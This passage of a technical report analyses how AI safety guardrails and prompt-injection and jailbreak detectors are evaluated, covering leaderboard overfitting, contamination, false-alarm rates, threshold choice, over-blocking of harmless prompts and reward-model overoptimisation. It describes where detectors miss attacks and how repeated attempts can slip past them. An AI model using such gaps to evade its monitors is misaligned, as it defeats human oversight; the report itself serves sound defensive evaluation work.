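*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a more recent report written for a hackathon, seems less reassuring. It puts the average discrepancy between public and private scores at 5–10% of the range of public scores. However, this measure ignores the direction of each difference, so chance alone makes it positive. The average also includes competitions whose private data came from a later period.

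In one contest to forecast Walmart sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores. Sales had risen every June for years, but they didn't rise in the June that decided the contest, and some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the final rankings. Bönisch and Losaria treat this as overfitting to the leaderboard. Strictly, most of the loss is a shift gap, caused by a change in the data, since the multiplier suited the public month. Still, the case shows that tuning to a narrow sample can make a system more vulnerable when the data change.

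### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania and colleagues argue that the models were too similar for selection to do much harm. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with an expected 62% if their mistakes were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors, which would reduce the excess in the example with 100 variants and 500 items from 3.4 points to about 2.1. Models from a large automated search on CIFAR-10 were also highly similar.

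Other explanations are possible, and several may be true at once. Blum and Hardt suggest that people often behave like the Ladder without meaning to, because they only build on a variant that scores well above the previous best. Mania and colleagues also cite evidence that a test set is harder to overfit when it has many possible answers, as ImageNet does with its 1,000 classes.

Guardrails get only some of this protection. They usually choose between two answers, harmful and harmless, so the number of classes doesn't help. Similarity between variants probably does, at least when they are different seeds or settings of one detector. If 100 variants each have a true accuracy of 90%, with a correlation of 0.6 between them, the best score on 1,000 prompts would overstate accuracy by about 1.5 points. This is a rough guess, because nobody seems to have measured the correlation for guardrails,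 but it suggests that ordinary tuning on a benchmark of reasonable size inflates accuracy by only a point or two.

### What language models changed

The calculation assumes that the developer learns about the benchmark only through scores. But language models can also learn the test items from their training data, which include much of the public internet. This is called contamination. It belongs to the tuning gap, because fresh prompts of the same kind would expose it. The formula for the best of N variants doesn't limit it, however, because a model that has memorised the answers can score 100% on the first attempt.

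Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, accept that test-set reuse was, to their surprise, not the main problem for older benchmarks. They argue that leakage, including contamination, is now the most important problem. Every major language model they tested could describe standard Kaggle test datasets in detail. They propose treating an evaluation as leaked once someone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. The team worked at Kaggle and recommends competitions as the solution, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the finding about test datasets is still useful.

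Developers also still select among variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by having people vote between pairs of answers. The site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's scale. Some of such a gain could be real if the variants differ in quality. But in experiments on the live site, submitting several identical copies of a model could still raise the best score, and that advantage has to come from luck.

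### Safety benchmarks with new prompts

Three recent studies compared safety scores on old and new prompts. All three found some large drops, but in each study the new prompts also differed from the old ones in ways other than being new.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates a 2024 benchmark that measures how often language models refuse harmful requests. An automated pipeline rewrote all the old prompts and added 21 risk categories to the original 314. Another model graded each response as 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Across 14 models, the average score on the updated English prompts was 0.06 lower than on the 2024 prompts.

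The decline varied widely across models. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 lost 0.20, 0.19 and 0.14, together more than half of the total decline. The median model lost about 0.035. Two models scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets, but on the new set moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached them, so those scores don't measure the models themselves.

The pipeline was designed to produce more realistic prompts, so some of the decline is probably due to greater difficulty. Llama 3 8B also lost 0.09, and nobody could have tuned it to the published prompts because Meta released it in April 2024, about three months before the original benchmark appeared. But greater difficulty doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while Grok 4.3, which started at a similar 0.74, fell only to 0.72. Kimi K2's safety training may have resembled the old prompts,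 or the new wording may happen to exploit a weakness that Grok doesn't share, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

*Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies language models that read a log of an AI agent's actions and judge whether the agent behaved safely. To make the task harder, its pipeline, ROME, rewrote each of 100 unsafe logs from a public benchmark in three ways that made the danger less obvious. It left 100 safe logs unchanged. Zhang and Zhu measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged logs that are truly unsafe.

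| Judge | Original logs | Hidden risk | Ambiguous context | Misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.2 | 57.7 | 80.2 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.9 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 27.0 | 47.6 | 63.8 |
| Average | 59.9 | 44.2 | 60.2 | 58.5 |

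Only the logs with hidden risks were harder for every judge. The other two kinds of rewriting barely changed the average, and some judges did better on them than on the originals. This counts against memorisation as the main explanation, because judges that had memorised the public logs should have done worse after any substantial rewriting. The six judges also ranked almost the same on the hidden-risk logs as on the originals, with only the top two changing places. That resembles the ImageNet result and suggests that these logs are simply harder. Newer models do better on them but still miss some, with GPT-5.2 catching 84% and GPT-5 catching 71%.

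The largest reported drop is for guardrails. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 private ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the private ones. Young suggests that it may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this.

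Part of the problem is that the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. They make up 38% of the public set (500 prompts) and 7% of the private set (ten prompts). A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the public set for this reason alone. Recall, the share of harmful prompts a guardrail catches, can be calculated separately from Young's totals. The table gives ranges because the totals don't show how each guardrail handled the ten harmless private prompts.

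| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, private | Recall, public | Recall, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts accounts for essentially the whole drop. Qwen3Guard-8B lost 57 points, and the mix explains at most about one of them, because the model did about equally well on harmful and harmless public prompts. Its recall fell from about 90% to about a third, far more than chance or selection among variants could produce.

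Difficulty and contamination remain as possible explanations. Young wrote the private prompts in a subtler style than most of the public ones and lists as a limitation that they may be biased toward styles expected to succeed. Difficulty also varied widely within the public data. Across all the guardrails, the error rate was 9–28% on the categories of one public benchmark and 55–57% on two other public collections. A further increase in errors on deliberately subtle prompts would not be surprising, even if no guardrail had ever seen the public ones.

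The three guardrails with the highest public accuracy finished in the opposite order on the private prompts. This may be a sign of overfitting, since harder images and hidden risks had left the rankings almost intact. The evidence is suggestive at best, because with 145 prompts the 13-point difference between Qwen3Guard-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B is a little over two standard errors. The 57-point drop isn't an estimate of overfitting, but operators should still take the low private recall seriously, because a guardrail that misses subtle attacks is a problem whatever the cause.

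### How to separate difficulty from overfitting

The cleanest design would copy Kaggle's. The creators of a safety benchmark would write all the prompts, then publish a random half and keep the rest private. The halves would differ in difficulty only by chance, so a guardrail that later did worse on the private half would have a tuning gap. Testers can keep the private half secret if they run guardrails on their own computers, which is possible for models with public weights, such as the ones Young tested. Sending the prompts to a company's server would count as a leak under the rule Sculley and colleagues propose.

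Existing benchmarks often have no unused half, so researchers have to write new prompts by the original procedure and check, without relying on the systems under test, that they are as hard as the old ones. Recht and colleagues used the share of workers who picked each image, and human ratings of how obviously harmful a prompt is could serve the same purpose. It also helps to test several systems that predate the original benchmark. *AIR-BENCH Live* happened to include one, Llama 3 8B. Any drop in these older systems' scores must come from difficulty or chance, so a newer system whose score drops much more may be overfitted.

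ROME would need only a fourth rewrite that changes the wording of each log but leaves the danger as obvious as before. A drop in scores from the original to this version would suggest memorisation, and a further drop on the disguised versions would measure the effect of difficulty.

All of these designs need a lot of prompts. For a guardrail with 90% recall, each half needs about 560 harmful prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point tuning gap, and about 3,500 for a two-point gap. A private set of 145 prompts can reliably detect only gaps of about seven points or more, even when the public set is large. That would be enough to catch severe contamination but would probably miss the point or two that ordinary tuning adds.

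## What goes wrong when the metric differs from the goal?

Even with unlimited test data, a developer can choose a bad threshold if the metric doesn't match the operator's goal. With guardrails, the mismatch usually concerns false alarms, which have little effect on the score on most test sets but can cause serious problems in use.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. If a share π of all inputs is harmful, a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f has

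$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has 95% precision on a test set that is half harmful. If only one input in 1,000 is harmful, its precision falls to 1.9%, because out of a million inputs it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flags 49,950 harmless ones. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49% if recall stayed at 95%. Restoring 95% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.005%, or one false alarm per 20,000 harmless inputs.

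Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both settings, so the detector hasn't overfitted. Precision on a balanced test set mostly reflects the set's mix of positive and negative examples.

Low precision isn't always a problem. Fifty false alarms for each attack may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a quick second check, but probably not if it blocks the user.

### Which threshold has the best F1

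Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of the same quantities,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi + \pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

F1 is a fraction. Its numerator is twice the share of inputs that are harmful and caught, and its denominator is the share that are harmful plus the share that the detector flags. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold slightly, so that the detector flags an additional small share g of all inputs, and a share q of these additional inputs is harmful. The numerator grows by 2qg and the denominator by g, so F1 improves only if 2q is greater than the current F1. At the best threshold, an input that scores exactly at the threshold therefore has a chance of being harmful equal to half the best F1.

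When harmful inputs become rarer, an input with any given score is less likely to be harmful, so the best threshold rises. The table shows how much it rises for the detector in the earlier worked example, whose scores follow N(0,1) for harmless inputs and N(3,1) for harmful ones.

| Share of inputs that are harmful | Threshold with the best F1 | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
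| 50% | 1.46 | 7.3% | 94% | 93% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 1.7% | 81% | 84% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 2.77 | 0.28% | 59% | 68% | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 3.35 | 0.04% | 36% | 47% | 0.41 |

If a developer tunes a threshold of 1.46 on a balanced set of harmful and harmless inputs, then deploys it in a setting where one input in 1,000 is harmful, precision is 1.3% and F1 is 0.025.

Tuning F1 on a realistic mix of inputs would avoid this, but the resulting threshold may still not suit the operator. In the last row, the detector misses 64% of attacks because F1 is highest at the point where catching one more attack would add about four false alarms. Nobody chose that ratio, which follows from the detector's quality and the share of harmful inputs. An operator willing to accept 100 false alarms to stop one more attack would set the threshold at 2.27, which gives 77% recall and a 1.2% false-positive rate. F1 would fall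 to 0.11, although the operator would be better off. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error for their probes, which at least makes the ratio explicit.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tuned detectors this way for prompt injection, in which an attacker redirects a language model by adding instructions to the text it reads. They trained three detectors and gave each the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set that was 51% attacks. F1 on held-out test data could exceed 0.98, but the detectors also flagged about a third of a separate set of 872 harmless prompts about security, taken from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic is probably much lower.

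Across five training runs of each detector, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the difficult prompts. The lowest false-positive rates attainable at that F1 averaged 23% to 28%. For one detector, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 between runs, while test F1 varied by only about 0.002, probably because almost any threshold separated the easy test prompts. F1 was therefore little help in choosing one.

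Strictly, these false alarms belong to the shift gap, since the difficult prompts differ from the tuning data. But the choice of harmless test prompts is also part of the metric, and a metric calculated on easy prompts gives a developer no reason to fix false alarms on difficult ones.

### Why AUROC can improve while strict-limit recall falls

AUROC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. An operator with a limit of 0.1% on false positives uses only the first thousandth of that range, which contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC. Better recall at false-positive rates the operator would never accept can therefore raise a detector's AUROC a lot.

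Suppose a developer compares the detector from the worked example with a second one, whose harmful scores have a lower mean (2.6) and a smaller standard deviation (0.5).

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.983 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| Second | 0.990 | 97% | 71% | 16% |

The second detector has the better AUROC because it gives few attacks very low scores. But it also gives few attacks very high scores, so at the 0.1% limit it catches about a third as many as the first detector. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some jailbreak detectors with high AUROC had low recall in practice.

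A guardrail may also rank content well but have a poor default threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guardrails by AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall, and by F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5. On a set of chatbot responses, ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 91% but an F1 of 26%. It ranked the responses well, but most of the harmful ones must have scored below 0.5. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best average AUPRC, while the team's own LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1. An operator could move the threshold, but tuning it requires knowing what share of inputs are harmful, which Lek and colleagues point out is often unknown.

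### Guardrails that block too much

If developers measure only how many attacks a guardrail blocks, a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score. Some early prompt-injection detectors came close to doing so. Li and Liu (2024) suspected that detectors reacted to words such as "ignore" regardless of context, and in *InjecGuard* they built a test called NotInject to measure this.

They compared how often words appear in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise narrow the resulting list to 113 trigger words. A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, of which a third contain one of these words, a third contain two and a third contain three. The table gives some of the 2024 results.

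| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | NotInject prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 28.3% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

PromptGuard caught the most attacks of the four detectors, but it also flagged more than 99% of the benign prompts in NotInject. NotInject is one-sided too, because a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. LlamaGuard 3 got an almost perfect score while missing 72% of attacks.

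InjecGuard was Li and Liu's own solution. They fed single words and word fragments to a trained detector, noted which ones it classified as attacks, and had a language model write 1,000 harmless training prompts containing them. They then retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts that passed rose from 64% to 87%. They produced the new training prompts in much the same way as NotInject, again with one, two or three suspicious words each, though they didn't train on NotInject itself.

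The improvement didn't carry over to AI agents. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct steps of 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and collected 339 harmless tool outputs, the text that tools such as email search return to an agent. PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, flagged 29.5% of the outputs. It gave one of them, a message confirming a password update, the highest possible score. The training had fixed the cause of false alarms that the test measured, but agents encountered other causes.

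The false-positive rate per output also understates the disruption to users, because one flag can stop a whole task. PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. If false alarms were independent and each output had a false-positive rate of f, a task with m outputs would be blocked with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. A 1% rate would stop about 40% of tasks with 50 outputs. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

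Newer injection detectors show that over-blocking is avoidable. PromptGuard's first version flagged 31.9% of the AgentDojo outputs, while the two models in its second version flagged 0.6% and 0%. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged none at its default threshold and caught 82% of injected outputs when the threshold was set for 1% false positives. But a low false-positive rate doesn't mean a detector catches attacks. ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of harmless outputs by default, but caught only 0.7% of attacks when its threshold was set for 1% false positives.

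Over-blocking can also return when developers add protection. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), one extra detector increased false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 out of 339. The detector matched words by meaning, and a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration triggered it.

General guardrails, which look for harmful content of all kinds, now do well on NotInject. Lek and colleagues tested eight of them. On the prompts with three trigger words, the worst flagged 10.6% and two flagged none. The guardrails did less well on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 1.5% of NotInject and 23% of PHTest. A developer who checked only NotInject would have concluded that WildGuard rarely over-blocks.

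*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 18 guardrails on prompts, on the written reasoning that some language models produce before answering, and on final responses. It drew its harmless prompts from real conversations, and 57% of its distinct prompts were unsafe. The table shows the guardrails it found best balanced. The last column applies the precision formula to their error rates.

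| Guardrail and text judged | False-negative rate (missed harm) | False-positive rate | Precision on TRACE | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B, prompts | 9.6% | 9.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, final responses | 10.6% | 14.8% | 83.1% | 0.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, reasoning | 13.7% | 15.8% | 82.3% | 0.5% |

Even these would be hard to use as automatic blocks on ordinary traffic. Most of the other guardrails were less balanced. The two ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had false-positive rates far above their false-negative rates. The reverse was true of LlamaGuard-1, LlamaGuard-3-8B, LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and GPTSafeGuard.

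An F1 score doesn't show whether a guardrail mainly over-blocks or mainly misses harm. LlamaGuard-2 mainly over-blocks and LlamaGuard-3-8B mainly misses harm, but they had similar F1 scores on prompts, 70% and 73%. A guardrail that flagged every prompt would score between 70% and 73%, depending on how many times each prompt is counted. Five of the 18 guardrails scored below 70%.

The two studies disagree about ShieldGemma. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the 2B model passed 97.5% of the PHTest prompts and seemed to miss a lot of harm, while Wu and colleagues found that it over-blocks. The teams used different prompts and may also have turned the model's output into a verdict differently. A label like "over-blocking" describes a guardrail together with its threshold and instructions, so operators should measure both error rates in the configuration they plan to use.

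### Reward models: what happens as optimisation increases

None of these guardrail studies tracks how performance on the goal changes as a developer optimises the metric harder. Researchers have measured this for reward models, which predict how much people would like a chatbot's answer. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then adjust the chatbot to increase the predicted reward. This predicted reward is a proxy for what people prefer.

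Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following the curves

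$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

R is the average gold score, with the original chatbot at zero. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot's distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000. α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own α and β.

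Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-n sampling does best at d = α/(2β) and reinforcement learning at d = exp(α/β − 1). At twice its best distance, best-of-n sampling has lost its entire gain. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have had no warning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were in. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

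They describe two mechanisms. In the simplest case, the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normal with mean zero. An answer with proxy score x then has an expected gold score of

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

This is selection noise again, which makes the true gain smaller than the measured one, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline in gold score mainly to a second mechanism: optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

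*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, although another simple curve fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, gold scores have standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons, and each possible answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in gold score satisfies

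$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For best-of-N sampling, K is roughly log N, so the first part is almost the same as the earlier bound s√(2 ln N) for the luckiest of N variants, except that it limits a real gain instead of an illusory one. Once K exceeds about log(pM), more optimisation can't raise the limit and risks making the answers worse.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless preferences, √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while √M explained 72–80%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Either way, a developer needs far more data to optimise somewhat further safely.

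### How far the analogy with guardrails goes

Choosing a threshold involves much less optimisation than training a chatbot. Best-of-n sampling makes a new choice for every prompt and reinforcement learning changes billions of weights, while a threshold is one number for all inputs. Shire and Kim tried about 500 values for each detector, but no threshold can change which of two inputs scores higher. At worst, the chosen threshold is a bad point on a fixed ROC curve, and the operator can change it without retraining anything.

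The damage can still be large, because even slight optimisation of a bad enough metric causes harm. Maximising recall alone produces a guardrail that blocks everything, with no early stage in which the operator benefits. The reward-model curves are therefore a poor guide to how much a developer can safely tune a threshold.

They are more relevant when developers optimise the detector itself, by training its weights or searching automatically over architectures. They also apply when other people optimise against it. Someone who tries many versions of a request until one passes is doing best-of-n selection on the guardrail's score. Liu tested only fixed attacks, and so treats the resulting detection rates as upper bounds.

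Before correcting InjecGuard for trigger words, Li and Liu added training attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and tables, that their data had underrepresented. The share of attacks caught rose from 70% to 76%, and the share of ordinary harmless prompts that passed rose from 79% to 81%. But the share of NotInject prompts that passed fell from 75% to 64%. Without the NotInject results, the change would have seemed to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

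## Does a false-alarm limit set on test data hold in use?

Apart from sampling error, a threshold keeps its false-alarm rate on new data from the source used to calibrate it, but real traffic usually comes from somewhere else. In the tests described here, thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced rates from under 1% to 30% on new data. The rate tended to rise when the new data were harder than the calibration data and to fall when they were easier. Kramár and colleagues call poor generalization to production traffic a key remaining challenge for probes.

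### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then kept the thresholds fixed and scored 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages to chatbots.

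Four of the detectors read the model's internals. MTK and a linear probe learn from the same 1,600 stored examples. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusal. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the wording is. The table gives percentages, with recall averaged over twelve families of attacks.

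| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, range over four models | Llama-2: ToxicChat | Llama-2: WildChat | Llama-2: recall, Dolly threshold | Llama-2: recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 96.5 | 57.0 |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8 | 19.8 | 23.2 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 48.8 |
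| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 34.3 | 25.2 |

Of the 20 detector-model pairs, 19 exceeded the false-alarm limit on both WildChat and ToxicChat. The exception, HiddenDetect on Mistral, flagged so few inputs that it caught only 3.7% of attacks.

For MTK on Llama-2, the false-alarm rate on Dolly prompts left out of calibration stayed close to 5%. The tuning gap is therefore about zero, and nearly all of the 18.6-point excess on ToxicChat is the shift gap. If the scores were normally distributed, an increase from 5% to 23.6% would mean ToxicChat prompts score about 0.9 standard deviations higher than Dolly prompts. That is a moderate shift, less than twice the shift of 0.5 in the earlier worked example.

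Part of the reason may be that Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless examples that MTK and the linear probe learn from. The calibration prompts weren't among those examples, but they resembled them and got low scores, which set the threshold too low for people who write differently. Developers who calibrate on held-out data from their training source could easily have the same problem. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't learn from Dolly and still exceeded the limit on every model.

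Disguised attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts don't explain it either, since the rates barely changed when Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak. Thresholds set on one of the two real-user collections also transferred to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not exactly.

### Checking for chance

With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues asked how high the realized rate could plausibly go if the calibration and test prompts came from the same population. The prompts would then be exchangeable, meaning that every split of the 700 prompts into 200 for calibration and 500 for testing is equally likely.

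The realized rate then varies for two reasons: the threshold is uncertain, as the earlier beta result describes, and the test set is also a finite sample. With n calibration prompts, m test prompts and a mean rate of p, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n+2}\left(1+\frac{n+1}{m}\right).$$

For n = 200, m = 500 and p = 5.5%, the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points. The distribution is slightly right-skewed, so one test in 20 would have a realized rate above about 9%. Tehabsim and colleagues use this figure as their bound.

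On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairs exceeded 9%, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The other four, three of which used HiddenDetect, are consistent with no shift. Most pairs on the two collections still exceeded the bound after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The ToxicChat thresholds might have worked better only because ToxicChat had about 1,000 calibration prompts and Dolly had 200. As a second control, Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets as small as the Dolly set. The false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number, and collecting more Dolly prompts would not have corrected the threshold.

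### What it costs to restore the limit

An operator can bring the false-alarm rate back down by setting the threshold on real users' prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with ToxicChat, MTK's realized rates on new ToxicChat prompts were between 3.2% and 5.4%. But recall fell for 19 of the 20 pairs. The linear probe's recall fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, and GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. HiddenDetect's recall on Mistral rose from 3.7% to 9.4% because its Dolly threshold had been too strict for real traffic.

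Recalibration moved the threshold without changing how the probe ranked any prompt, so blaming it for the lost recall would be misleading. The probe's 95.4% recall on Llama-2 came with false alarms on about a fifth of real users' harmless prompts, so an operator with a 5% limit could never have had it. A report that pairs recall with the false-positive rate on curated prompts at the same threshold makes the detector look better than it can be in use.

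Many operators would consider even a 5% false-alarm rate too high. With a 1% limit set on ToxicChat, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% recall across the twelve families. MTK on Llama-3 had the best average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at this limit. The actual false-alarm rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or two to ten of the 500 test prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

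These are research detectors on small models, some several years old, and a company's production classifier may do much better. The attacks were also published ones that nobody had adapted to the detectors. Counting flagged attack prompts also doesn't measure how much harm a detector prevents. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that an automated judge had rated harmful, only three met a stricter standard of harm that someone could act on.

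### Uneven recall across attack families

Recall differed widely between families, which the average doesn't show. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family but caught only 11.4% of it at the 5% false-alarm limit. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for the same family but caught only 0.2%. If scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, those AUROCs would correspond to recall of about 72% and 63%.

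This family's scores are bunched just below the threshold. On Llama-2, lowering the threshold enough to flag 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts would raise recall from 11.4% to 100%. The false-positive rate would rise by 2.2 points, which is not much more than the standard deviation of 1.6 points from calibrating on 200 prompts. Whether a detector catches the whole family or almost none of it could therefore depend on which 200 prompts were used.

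The problem occurs in more than one family and with more than one detector. Of the 16 pairs with an internal detector, 11 had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but recall below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Nine still did after Tehabsim and colleagues left out the family just described.

They then tested whether MTK's stored examples cause the gaps. At each layer of the language model, MTK ranks these examples by their distance from the new prompt and counts how many harmful ones rank ahead of the nearest harmless ones. It flags prompts whose counts look unusual for a harmless prompt, so changing the stored examples can change any score. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful examples, either with ordinary harmful prompts as a control or with examples resembling the missed family. None of the new examples appeared in the test, and they set a new threshold for the 5% limit in each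 version. The table shows recall in percent, averaged over three sets of stored examples.

| Model | Missed family: original | Control | Targeted | Other eleven families: original | Control | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

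On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the targeted examples closed the gap completely but lowered recall on the other families by six or seven points. On Llama-2, the control lowered recall on the other families by about as much as the targeted examples did, so the targeted examples themselves don't seem to have caused the drop. On Mistral, they did not close the gap, and recall on the other families fell almost to zero. A developer who patches a detector after an incident and retests only the attack that got through would miss these side effects.

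A few formatting errors in the stored data also affected the results. On Llama-2, the pool of harmful examples contained three entries with such errors, and MTK's AUROC for the missed family tended to be higher when a random draw included more of them (rank correlation 0.83 over 50 draws). Part of MTK's apparent ability to recognize these attacks therefore came from malformed text.

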